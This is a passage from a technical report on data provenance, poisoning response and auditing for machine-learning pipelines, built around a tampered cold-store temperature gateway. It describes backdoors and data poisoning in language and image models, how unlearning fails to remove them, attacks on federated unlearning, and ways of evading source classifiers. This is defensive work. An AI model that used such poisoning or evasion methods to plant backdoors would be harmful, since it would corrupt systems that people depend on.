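| Full round | 657,086 | $13.14 | $0.13 |

Gas is the unit Ethereum uses to measure computing work, and a rollup is a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bundles. Oda measured the gas on a local test node and assumed fixed gas prices and an ether price of $4,000, so the dollar figures are projections. Issuing every record as a tradeable token would raise the total to 776,120 gas without making the records harder to falsify. Oda co-invented the patented mechanism behind Attestream, but others could check the figures because gas use is the same on any compatible network.

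At these prices, a supplier with 20 daily customers, all of whom train a model and pass it on, would generate about $81,000 in fees a year on Ethereum or $810 on a rollup. Registering 10,000 readings one by one would cost about $21,000 on Ethereum, while registering the root of a Merkle tree over them would cost $2.11.

Oda also notes that the design doesn't need a blockchain. The companies could keep the signed receipts in an audited database and periodically publish a hash of it. They would then have to trust the auditor for anything that happened between published hashes.

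Attestream also changes each customer's copy slightly so that the supplier can trace a leak. In a simulation with 50 customers, the supplier moved locations by about 55 metres and could identify the leaker from as few as 10 to 20 rows, if the leaker added little or no noise of its own. But these changes make it harder for customers to check whether they received the same data, because the hashes of their copies never match. The delivery record links each customer's copy to the original batch, but the blockchain program doesn't check that the copy came from that batch. A supplier could send one customer false data and still record a valid link. Two customers could still check their copies against each other by comparing the values and allowing for the expected noise.

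### Keeping the lineage confidential

Attestream's ledger contains hashes instead of the data, but it reveals who receives data, who trains models and how often they do so. A competitor could notice that the distributor had a new supplier. Oda suggests using a separate address for each stream, which hides names but may not hide an obvious pattern.

Hashes can also reveal short records. A competitor that knows everything in a row except the temperature could hash the row with each of the 801 values from −30.0 to 50.0 °C and see which hash matches the supplier's. The supplier can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and revealing that number only to people who may see the record.

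If all the entries are confidential, an insurer or a customer further along the chain can't check them. One compromise is to publish only the roots and show the full log to an auditor. The auditor can then confirm that the log matches the roots the distributor published at the time.

### Standards for describing origin

Companies also need a common way to describe their data. Nineteen members of the Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote a set of provenance standards. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they published version 1.0.0 in July 2024. OASIS, a standards organisation, then set up a committee, sponsored by Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat, to develop the standards further.

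The committee's first draft of *Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* is dated 7 May 2026. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a public review that ended on 12 June. A committee draft must go through several more steps to become an approved OASIS standard, so companies that adopt it now should expect changes.

OASIS's *Call for Participation* describes tags for databases, tables and columns. Such a tag could record that a temperature column came from a certain manufacturer, but it wouldn't identify the row that an intruder changed. The distributor would need hashes for that, and would still need tags to record what "spoiled" means and what the supplier allows customers to do with the data.

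### A log preserves false readings

A log protects whatever its users put into it, including false data. If the probe with the ice pack reports 4.1 °C, the gateway will hash the value, the contractor will sign the root and the ledger will preserve it. Attestream has the same problem with models. A customer can register a meaningless string as the hash of a model that doesn't exist, for $3.54 on Ethereum or about 4 cents on a rollup. Oda acknowledges this and suggests that suppliers reserve the right to inspect some of the registered models.

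An append-only log also makes errors harder to correct. The distributor can't delete the false entry, so it has to add a correction that points to it. Every program that reads the log must then look for corrections, or it will keep using the old value. The distributor should put only hashes of the readings in the log and store the readings elsewhere, so that it can delete them if necessary.

### Averages, joins and samples

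A Merkle proof works only for the exact record that someone hashed. Shipment 4 spent 52 hours in the cold store, so its mean temperature of 7.9 °C comes from 3,120 readings by one probe. None of the proofs for those readings applies to the mean. Storing the hashes of all the readings with the mean would add about 100 KB to a 100-byte row. The distributor could instead store the probe's serial number and the start and end times, which identify the same readings in a few dozen bytes.

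Some steps make every row depend on every other row. For example, training programs often subtract a column's average from each of its values. If one of 1,048,576 readings is 5 °C too high, this subtraction changes every other row by only about 0.000005 °C, but a complete record of dependencies would still list all the rows as affected.

A join can introduce errors even when both input tables are correct. If the partner matches Tuesday's shipments with Friday's temperatures, the log will still correctly show two authentic tables and a signed result. Someone would have to rerun the join on the stored inputs with the correct program to find the mistake. Rerunning a step also restores the link between input and output rows, but it requires access to the raw data and the original software.

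A dishonest operator can manipulate a sample through the choice of random seed. The distributor could try 1,000 seeds and record only the one that left out its worst shipments. Repeating the step would confirm that the recorded seed produced the sample, but not that the seed was chosen fairly. The partners could prevent this by agreeing on the seed before anyone sees the data. C2PA recommends separate manifests for the training and test partitions, so that others can compare the partitions' statistics for signs of cherry-picking.

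VAMP treats splits and samples as "facsimiles", which are datasets that their publisher believes to be related. This links one dataset to another, but it relies on the publisher's word and doesn't show where each row came from.

### Missing entries

Many datasets are plain text or binary files with no room for a manifest. For these, both VAMP and C2PA allow the manifest to be stored in a separate file beside the data. In VAMP, the manifest for *training.csv* is *training.csv.man*. Anyone who copies only the data file loses the provenance. The pipeline should therefore quarantine any file without a manifest. If it accepts such files, an attacker can avoid the check by deleting the manifest.

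An operator's omissions from its own log are harder to notice. Suppose the model's manifest lists three training datasets, but the distributor used four. The three hashes are correct, and nothing in the model file reveals the fourth dataset. An outsider could retrain the model and compare the results, but parallel processors can round numbers differently from run to run, so even retraining on the same data may not reproduce the same file.

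An attestation could help if the training took place in an enclave that recorded every file it read. C2PA allows a model's manifest to include one. The attestation would still depend on the hardware's signing key staying secret, which the WireTap attack shows isn't guaranteed. Cryptographic proofs of training, which Oda mentions as future work, would remove the need to trust the hardware.

### Known origin and fitness for training

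Provenance records can help users assess whether data is fit for purpose, but they may not be enough. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) goes further, stating that a central store of these records lets users make that assessment. If a record shows that readings came from a freezer, the distributor knows not to train a fruit-store model on them. But readings from the right store may still be too old, too few or wrong, and a record of their origin may show none of this.

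In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tried to separate the two questions using text about financial risk. He trained classifiers to identify which of seven language models had written a passage, then had another model rewrite the passages.

| Passages | Classifier based on word counts | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translated to another language and back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
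| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten to avoid detection | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% | 9.4% |

Guessing a text's source would be right about 14% of the time. When Armstrong trained a classifier on examples of the same kinds of rewriting, its accuracy returned to above 99%, but an attacker could choose a kind the classifier has never seen. Working out the source later from the text is therefore unreliable, which supports recording it when someone creates the data.

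In the second part, Armstrong used a small language model to generate 160 passages, then trained it further on half of them. He repeated this three times. One rule for choosing the passages kept those that were hardest for the source classifier to assign to a single known model. Another kept those that a separate language model predicted best. After each round, he measured the trained model's perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on 200 paragraphs written by people.

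Perplexity rose by an average of 7.37 points per round with the source rule, 7.54 with the predictability rule and 7.39 with random selection. If the first two rules were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.17 points about 75% of the time. With only five runs per rule, the test was likely to detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so Armstrong doesn't claim that the rules are equivalent.

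The experiment is also a weak test of recorded provenance because the same model wrote all 160 passages in each round, so even a perfect record of their origin could not have helped to choose between them. The source rule measured how much a passage resembled other models' work. Armstrong's distinction between origin and fitness is still sound, but the freezer readings illustrate it at least as well as his results do.

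The distributor should therefore check the origin and fitness of every dataset. It can check the origin with signatures and hashes, and it has to use a trusted hold-out set or compare the data with other measurements to check fitness.

### Responsibility for false data

Defenders of provenance can reply that it is useful even when it doesn't detect false data, because it records who is responsible for the data. W3C includes "agents bearing responsibility" among the main parts of its provenance model. Oda makes a similar argument about invented model hashes. The blockchain program accepts them, but they remain tied to the customer that signed them.

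A supplier may act differently if it can be blamed for false data. Suppose a false temperature saves the cold store's owner €200 per shipment, and inspectors catch one false temperature in 20. A penalty above €4,000 would make cheating unprofitable on average, but the distributor can collect the penalty only by proving where the reading came from. Without a signed record from the probe, the owner could blame the gateway, and the contractor could blame the manufacturer.

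The contractor's signature on the March root shows what the gateway forwarded, so a company that only passed on false data may be unfairly blamed for it. Each company should sign what it received as well as what it sent.

This argument is strongest for suppliers with a contract, a known address and enough money to pay a penalty. It is much weaker for images from a lapsed web domain, whose new owner may be anonymous. It also depends on someone eventually discovering the falsehood, and a well-hidden backdoor may never be found.

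Provenance also helps to remove false data, even if nobody can pay. Once the distributor knows that the March readings are false, it can follow root A through the log to the hourly averages, the joined table, the training set and the model. Without those entries, it would have to suspect every model it had trained since March.

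## Tracing and repairing the damage from a bad source

Suppose an engineer finds an intruder's program in June on the gateway that serves 12 cold stores. The program has been lowering temperature readings since sometime in March. The distributor has retrained its spoilage model every month since then and still uses the latest version to approve shipments.

### The first days

The distributor should stop importing the gateway's readings at once, including copies that arrive through the manufacturer's API or the logistics partner. It can quarantine new readings instead of rejecting them, because they may help show what the intruder's program does.

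Next, it should preserve the evidence. Reinstalling the gateway's software would stop the attack but also erase the program and its timestamps. Someone should first copy the gateway's storage, the raw files, the logs and every model trained since the winter, and record a hash of each copy. The distributor will need the poisoned models later to test whether a repair has removed their faults.

The first bad record can usually be dated only to within a range. Suppose a technician's thermometer matched the probes on 3 March, and the readings first conflict with the compressors' power use on 19 March. The distributor should treat everything after the technician's check as bad until it knows more, because losing 16 days of good readings probably does less harm than training on false ones. The end date needs the same care. Equifax's early notices, for example, ended the affected period two days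 too soon.

The distributor can then use the lineage log to find the datasets and models that used these readings. Some uses are easy to miss. A validator that learned its normal range from April's data may now accept false temperatures. A hold-out set that contains the gateway's readings can't reliably show whether the repair worked. Another model may have trained on labels that the spoilage model produced.

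Meanwhile, people should inspect shipments from the 12 stores. For past shipments from other stores, the distributor can rerun the predictions with an unaffected model and look for results that change from "sound" to "spoiled", starting with food that may still be on sale. Rerunning the predictions isn't enough for the 12 stores, because even a perfect model would have approved a warm shipment that the gateway reported at 4 °C.

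The distributor should warn partners as soon as it has a plausible range of dates for the false readings, and within the exchange agreement's deadline for correction notices. If it waits until it knows the cause, a partner may retrain on those readings in the meantime.

### Going back or starting again

The main repairs differ in what they cost and what they guarantee.

| Repair | Cost | Guarantee |
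|---|---|---|
| Return to a model saved before the first bad record | Storage, and everything the model has learned since | No influence from later records, if the date is right |
| Retrain without the source | A full training run | No influence from the records removed |
| Retrain one of 20 equal, separately trained parts | About 5% of a full run, plus lower accuracy from the start | No influence from the records removed |
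| Approximate machine unlearning | Up to 10% of a full run in the main test | Usually none |

Returning to an earlier model requires a saved copy. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that each training step builds on all the steps before it, so an operator can't just subtract one record's effect. They quote cloud storage at 2 to 6 cents per gigabyte a month, compared with at least 25 cents an hour for a rented graphics processor. The February model can replace the June one within minutes, but it hasn't been trained on any of the spring's data.

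For a small model trained on a table, full retraining may take only minutes or hours, so the distributor should do it. The other repairs matter more for large neural networks.

### When some bad records remain

Retraining removes the effect of bad records only if the operator finds them and leaves them out. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, use the term "discovery rate" for the share of bad records that the operator has found. If the bad records are random labelling mistakes, any that remain cause errors mostly on those same records. If they all contain the same trigger, a few missed records can teach the model the whole backdoor again. An operator who found half of 500 poisoned documents would leave 250 in the training data, which was enough to plant a backdoor in the language models that Souly and colleagues trained.

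The operator can use confirmed bad records to search for the rest. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that does this for poisoned images with subtle changes and no trigger. It found more than 480 of 500 such images in a training set of 50,000. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were harmless, but it removed at most 2% of the set, so it lost little good data.

Removing everything the gateway sent after 3 March avoids this search. It removes unnoticed bad readings, but also good ones. It doesn't help if the intruder also controls another source.

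### Dividing the training data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which limits in advance how much of a system one record can affect. The operator divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. If a record turns out to be bad, the operator deletes it and retrains only the model whose shard contained it, which produces a system equivalent to one trained without the record.

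Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for people who ask a company to delete their data, and explicitly excluded poisoning. Deletion requests are usually few, whereas a bad source may supply hundreds of false records. Suppose 500 bad records are spread at random over 20 equal shards. The chance that a particular shard receives none is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, and the chance that at least one of the 20 receives none is about one in seven billion. The operator would almost certainly have to retrain the models for all 20 shards.

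For *N* records, *S* shards and *K* bad records spread at random, the expected number of records to retrain on is

*N*[1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ] − *K*

With 100,000 records and 20 shards, this gives:

| Bad records | Where they are | Records to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random shard | 4,999 |
| 10 | Spread at random | 40,116 |
| 60 | Spread at random | 95,333 |
| 500 | Spread at random | 99,500 |
| 500 | All in one source's shard | 4,500 |

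If each shard holds one source, the operator can also drop that source's model from the vote on the first day, before retraining anything.

Within each shard, SISA adds the data in slices and saves the model before each new slice. If each slice holds one month of data, the operator can restart from the model saved after the last good month. However, each stage trains on all the slices so far, so the late stages take most of the computation. With 12 monthly slices, repairing bad data from December takes about 15% of a full run, but repairing data that went bad in March takes 96%. Slicing doesn't help with decision trees, a common choice for tabular data, because the operator has to rebuild a tree when new data arrives.

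Sharding can reduce accuracy because each model sees less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining 4.63 times faster on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. In a test with 10 shards and a smaller set of photographs, starting from a model already trained on public images reduced this kind of loss to under 1 percentage point.

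Those tests divided the data at random. Dividing it by source could reduce accuracy more when the sources differ. If only one shard contains fruit stores, the 19 models that were never trained on them can outvote the one that was. Bourtoule and colleagues didn't measure this effect. When they grouped records by how likely their owners were to request deletion, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%, but they attribute that loss to unequal shard sizes.

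*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence on mixed sources. In its language model, each data owner trains a separate module alongside a frozen public model, and a router chooses which modules process each piece of text. Modules trained without the public model as an anchor diverged so much that they were hard to merge. With the anchor, seven modules trained on very different data, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, raised the public model's average score on 31 tasks by a relative 41%. Sources can therefore be separable without ruining accuracy, at least in a large model with a strong shared base.

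The operator can remove an owner's module without retraining, but poison in the public model would affect every module. An optional last step also tunes the whole router on public text that the owners choose, so a bad owner's choices could still influence the router after that owner's module is removed.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finer division, in which each source shares most of the network but also trains its own fixed selection of extra neurons. The paper's running example is making the model forget the details of a news article. A backdoor may be harder to forget if the shared neurons have also learned it.

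### Whether unlearning removes poison

Approximate machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on certain records. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods, giving each the full list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

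They used ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 50,000 small photographs, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, with 25,000 film reviews. There were four kinds of poison:

- Indiscriminate poison lowered the image model's overall accuracy.
- Targeted poison made the image model misclassify one chosen photograph.
- A backdoor made GPT-2 misjudge reviews that contained the word "Disney".
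- Gaussian poison added faint random noise, which did no harm but left a measurable trace in either model.

None of the eight unlearning methods removed every kind of poisoning. The table gives the image model's accuracy, in per cent, after indiscriminate poisoning and ten passes of unlearning.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2 | 89.2 |
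| Further training on the good images | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to disagree with the old model on the bad images | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Further training of the last three layers | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| Retraining the last three layers from scratch | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the bad images | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Gradient ascent left the model no better than guessing, which would score 10%. Further training on good images usually failed against targeted and Gaussian poison, though it appears to repair the model almost completely with little computation. An operator who checked only overall accuracy would have put a poisoned model back into service.

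Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the damage is hard to undo. Poisoned records move a model's parameters further than ordinary records do, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to move them back. They also move the parameters in a direction that good records barely affect, so further training on good records doesn't correct the change. Experiments with simpler linear models supported both explanations.

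The test favoured the methods by giving them a complete list of the poisoned data, which a real operator would rarely have. The targeted attack fooled the model on only about 30% of the chosen photographs even before unlearning, and the researchers concede that the unlimited changes in their indiscriminate attack may not be realistic. Both models are small by current standards.

### Newer methods and replies

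Some earlier results were more hopeful. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a method for removing triggers when the operator has found only some of the poison. The method weakens the parameters that matter most to the known bad records. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an older version called SSD. SSD failed in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, who attributed the difference to their attacks being more adversarial than the trigger patterns in earlier work.

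Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues give the fuller explanation that Potion relies on the damage being in a few places in the network, which is plausible for a trigger but not for random mislabelling. Their method, REM, adds new neurons to the trained model, steers the corruption into them and then switches them off. It performed well on random label errors, swaps between two classes and triggers when between 10% and 100% of the bad records were known. The tests didn't include the targeted attacks that the older methods failed against, so they don't refute Pawelczyk and colleagues.

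*MUBox* (2025), a separate benchmark, also found that success varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings. Results also depend on how the operator applies a method. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses gradient ascent on a model that summarises text, but in very small steps. Every ten steps, it checks the model's quality and restores the previous version if quality has fallen below 95% of its original level. Repairing the effect of about 1,000 poisoned examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and barely reduced the quality of the summaries.

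For now, unlearning seems reasonable as a stopgap when retraining would take weeks, but not as the final repair for a model that makes safety decisions.

### Testing the repaired model

A common test of unlearning checks whether the model's error on a deleted record is still suspiciously low. Most of the eight methods did well on this test, even though Gaussian poison showed that traces remained. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", describes poison as a valuable test because it examines the model's behaviour. A bad record can still affect that behaviour after the model stops reproducing the record.

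An operator can use Gaussian poison to rehearse a repair before it needs one. It adds random noise *ξ* with standard deviation *ε* to some records in a trial copy of the data, keeps a list of the noise, trains a model and runs the unlearning method. For each marked record, it then calculates

*I* = (*g* · *ξ*) / (*ε*‖*g*‖)

where *g* lists how the model's error changes with each input value of the original, unmarked record. If no influence remains, the values of *I* average about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. With 750 marked records, the standard error of the average is about 0.04, so an average of 0.2 would be strong evidence that the method had failed.

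A backdoor can remain even when a repaired model does well on this test. Two of the eight methods weakened the effect of Gaussian poison on GPT-2 but did not remove the backdoor. The distributor should also test the repaired model on inputs like those in the attack. For the gateway, these would be warm shipments with lowered readings, tested alongside ordinary shipments from the same stores.

The operator should run these tests after any removal, even one that a supplier requests. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies poisoned records along with others that hide their effect, then asks the operator to delete the records that hide it. If a suspect supplier asks the operator to remove 50 rows, it is safer to remove all of that supplier's rows.

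### Removing a federated partner's influence

In federated learning, deleting a malicious partner's updates doesn't undo the damage, because the honest partners computed their later updates from a model the malicious partner had already changed. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0. Two honest partners want it to be 1, a malicious one wants it to be 10, and each sends an update that would move it halfway to that partner's target. If the server averages the updates, the parameter moves to 2, so in the second round each honest partner sends an update of −0.5 to bring it back towards 1. Deleting the malicious partner's updates and reapplying the honest ones then leaves the parameter at 0, whereas two rounds of training without the malicious partner would have brought it to 0.75.

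| Round | Each honest update | Malicious update | Model after averaging | Model with honest partners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

If the server now subtracts the malicious partner's share of both averages, the model returns to 0 instead of 0.75. The honest partners' second-round updates were correcting the damage, so they are wrong for a model that was never damaged.

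Restoring a model saved before the malicious partner joined, or retraining from scratch without that partner, avoids this problem. But retraining from scratch requires every honest partner to take part in every round, and some may have left or deleted their data.

Researchers have proposed faster alternatives to full retraining. *FedUP* (2025) compares the latest honest and malicious updates and, among the parameters on which they differ most, sets the largest to zero. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a short record of the malicious updates, uses a substitute dataset to calculate updates that cancel them, and then lets the honest partners train further. The paper reports recovery comparable to full retraining in far fewer rounds, and attack success close to zero, on three datasets.

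Both methods need the malicious partner's own updates. A server that uses secure aggregation has only the sums of participants' updates, so in practice it can only return to an earlier model or retrain from scratch. An accomplice the server has missed can also attack the repair. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, 2025) shows that malicious participants can send updates during unlearning that keep the model poisoned. It also proposes a defence in which the server estimates the participants' updates during unlearning and uses a filter to check that its estimates are accurate.

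### Data that others have already received

By June, the distributor may have sent its joined table to an insurer, which may have trained a model on it and sold the predictions. The distributor can't delete any of this, but it can send the insurer the hashes of the affected tables, the row numbers and dates, an explanation of the error and, if possible, corrected values. Listing only the gateway's raw readings wouldn't be enough, because the insurer received averages, which have different hashes.

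The insurer then has to trace where it used the data and warn its customers. The distributor's delivery records list the companies it supplied, but not those that later got a copy from someone else. The distributor could publish hashes of the affected files so that anyone with an exact copy can recognise it, but a table converted to another format would not match.

A company that bought only a finished model can't retrain it without the bad records, because it never had the training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair for this case. The method uses a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption to estimate how the corruption changed the model's parameters, then subtracts that change. The paper reports that this nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy. The buyer has to know what the corruption looks like, so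 the distributor's warning should include a few of the false readings next to the true ones.

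## Auditing the pipeline against guidance and law

To repair the damage from the gateway, the distributor needed to have lineage records, saved models and a clean hold-out set before anyone found the intruder's program. An audit checks for them in advance. The assessor may be a customer, an insurer, a regulator or a colleague from another department.

### What to ask for and what to test

A written procedure shows that someone planned a control. The assessor also has to see the control work.

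| Ask for | Then test |
|---|---|
| The source register | Pick one prediction and trace every input back to the instrument or person that recorded it |
| Reports from the automated checks | Find out who reviewed the quarantined data and why they released it |
| The lineage log | Recompute the hash of one training set and compare the log's roots with copies that partners hold |
| Correction notices from suppliers | Follow one corrected row into the current model's training set |
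| The trusted hold-out set | Find out who can edit it and whether any tested source supplied part of it |
| The recovery plan | Restore last winter's model and time how long it takes |

The assessor should choose which predictions, files and dates to audit, because the operator could pick the ones with the best records. The assessor should also examine any check that has never rejected anything, since it may never have been switched on.

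Many operators would probably struggle with the first test. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU about data quality and regulation, for about an hour each, between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models, in fields such as banking, retail and health, and four had legal or compliance jobs in the audit industry. The researchers also asked what each person's team would really do in three hypothetical situations: a model served some groups badly, a promising dataset had an unclear origin, and an audit was approaching.

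The practitioners described traceability as "partial at best" once data had passed through several systems. One data scientist at a bank joked that reconstructing a dataset's full history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". An engineer could show an auditor the previous month's tests but not what had happened at every step, and the engineer's team drew lineage diagrams only after something had gone wrong. Documentation kept in different places was inconsistent. Several people said they would block the dataset of unclear origin, but one admitted that the team might try it anyway to see if it helped.

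Wang and Groth relied on participants' accounts of their own work and had no access to the systems they described. They recruited through professional contacts and events, and most participants worked for large companies. The study is therefore good evidence that these gaps exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are. Smaller companies may have worse records, or simpler pipelines that are easier to trace.

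One compliance specialist described teams that felt free to do as they liked between the first legal approval and the next major review. An audit of a pipeline that retrains every month should therefore cover a recent model as well as the one the lawyers approved.

### The agencies' two sets of guidance

Security agencies have published two documents that an assessor can use as checklists. NSA (2025) announced the first, on AI data security, on 22 May 2025. In it, agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand recommend ten practices, whose effects on integrity differ.

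| Practice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Reduces false data at the source and helps to trace it |
| 2. Check hashes in storage and transit | Detects later changes |
| 3. Sign datasets and every revision | Detects later changes and identifies who made a revision |
| 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure | Protects data during processing |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Limits who can change stored data |
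| 6. Encrypt data | Keeps data secret, and protects it in transit |
| 7. Use certified storage devices | Protects stored data |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Keeps data secret |
| 9. Delete data securely | Keeps old data secret |
| 10. Repeat risk assessments | Depends on what the assessment covers |

Only the first practice deals directly with data that was false before it arrived. An operator could follow the other nine and still train on the reading from the probe with the ice pack. The eighth can make false data harder to find, because it includes federated learning, which hides partners' records from the operator.

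NSA, CISA and partner agencies give most of their advice on false data later in the document, where they discuss the risks of the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. They recommend checking datasets before ingestion, looking for anomalies, comparing sources and repeating validation whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. An assessor who used only the list of ten would miss much of this advice.

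Two of the recommendations need qualifying. The agencies suggest that when there are few poisoned examples, adding clean data can outnumber them. The backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues later in 2025 suggest that this offers little protection, so an assessor shouldn't accept a large dataset as a defence. The agencies also suggest combining several models so that poison affects only some of them. As with sharded training, this works best if each model learns from different sources.

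The second document covers the whole AI supply chain, including models, software and hardware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it on 16 October 2025, and the official text on its website dates from 5 March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined the revised version. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) summarises the changes, listing new advice on revising risk management, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing models' performance.

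The later guidance is easier to use in an interview because it gives a key question for each risk. For poisoning, the assessor asks how the operator makes sure that nobody has maliciously tampered with its training data. "We check the hashes" would be an incomplete answer because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out, a hash check doesn't cover changes made before the supplier published the data.

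The 2025 guidance advises against storing suspicious data, while the later text recommends holding outside data on isolated systems until it passes basic tests. Isolation seems better because it preserves evidence. The later text also warns that a performance test is invalid if someone has poisoned the reference data, so the assessor should ask who can edit the hold-out set.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre reports that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims. It doesn't name the organisations or describe the damage, so the claim does little to help an assessor estimate how likely an attack is.

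### Whether suppliers can certify their data

NSA, CISA and partner agencies advise operators to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's systems are "free from known compromised data". Because the certificate covers only data the supplier knows is compromised, a supplier can easily meet this condition, especially if it never tests its data. Equifax could have signed such a certificate in good faith on 18 March 2022, the day after its scores began to go wrong.

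The agencies ask more of curators, the people who compile public datasets. Curators should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Nobody can establish this by inspecting a large dataset. If 250 of 10 million documents were poisoned, a curator would have to read about 120,000 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and would then have to recognise it as poison.

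The agencies describe filtering the data behind large general-purpose models as "a best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical to prescribe exact methods. Text collected automatically from the web may have no curator to sign it. The agencies advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists.

A certificate is more useful if it covers facts the supplier can know and the customer can check. It could state the file's hash, the sources, the supplier's tests and their results, and the date. The supplier could also promise to report any problem it finds later. NSA, CISA and partner agencies take a step towards this by asking model developers for evidence that their filters work.

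The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends several measures that would support such a certificate. Operators should require an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components that can include the sources of its training data. Contracts can also give customers the right to audit a supplier, and suppliers should report incidents when they discover them. A small distributor may not be able to win audit rights from a large weather company, but it could still compare the company's forecasts with measured temperatures and send an inspector with a thermometer to the cold store.

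### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main data duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. High-risk systems include many that affect people's access to jobs, education or credit, and some safety components of products.

Article 10, as adopted in 2024, covers training, validation and testing data. Providers must have suitable procedures for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, address where it came from, and look for harmful biases and gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose. This wording allows for imperfect data, but a provider that had never checked a supplier's feed would find it hard to argue that it had done its best.

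Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components, and inputs designed to mislead the model. The article's general security duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", which may not cover the cold store's owner, who has permission to send readings. But the clause on poisoning doesn't repeat that limit, so a provider would be unwise to leave its partners out of the risk assessment.

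A deployer, meaning a company that only uses a high-risk system, has a narrower duty under Article 26. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

A model that decides whether people are creditworthy would generally be high-risk. The distributor's spoilage model probably isn't, because food storage is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses. The 2026 amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the term excludes systems intended only to optimise performance or to check aspects of quality unrelated to safety. The distributor could still use Articles 10 and 15 as a standard in its contracts.

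The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, as reported in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk duties would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association that described the final text shortly before publication, gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
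|---|---|
| Stand-alone system, such as one for credit decisions | 2 December 2027 |
| System embedded in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union explains in the recitals that the technical standards were late, as were the national bodies and procedures for assessing compliance. An assessor working in late 2026 can therefore report how prepared a pipeline is but can't yet find it in breach of these duties. For the current wording, the assessor can use Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks additions in green and deletions in red.

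The amendments also allow more companies to process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help an assessor find errors that mainly affect one group.

### Testing with deliberate corruption

An assessor can test the checks by putting errors into a copy of the data and counting how many the pipeline catches. For the distributor, the errors should be spread across API responses, a partner's file and the distributor's own tables. With the owner's permission, someone could also put an ice pack beside a probe. The assessor should list every error beforehand and give the staff only a hash of the list, so that neither side can change the list afterwards. The test also needs ordinary batches, because a pipeline that quarantined everything would catch every error.

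The choice of errors can decide the result. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, built a program called SAVAGE that searches for the errors that do the most harm. The user chooses a type of error, such as missing values, wrong labels or the selective loss of whole rows, and sets the largest share of rows it may affect. The program then works in two stages:

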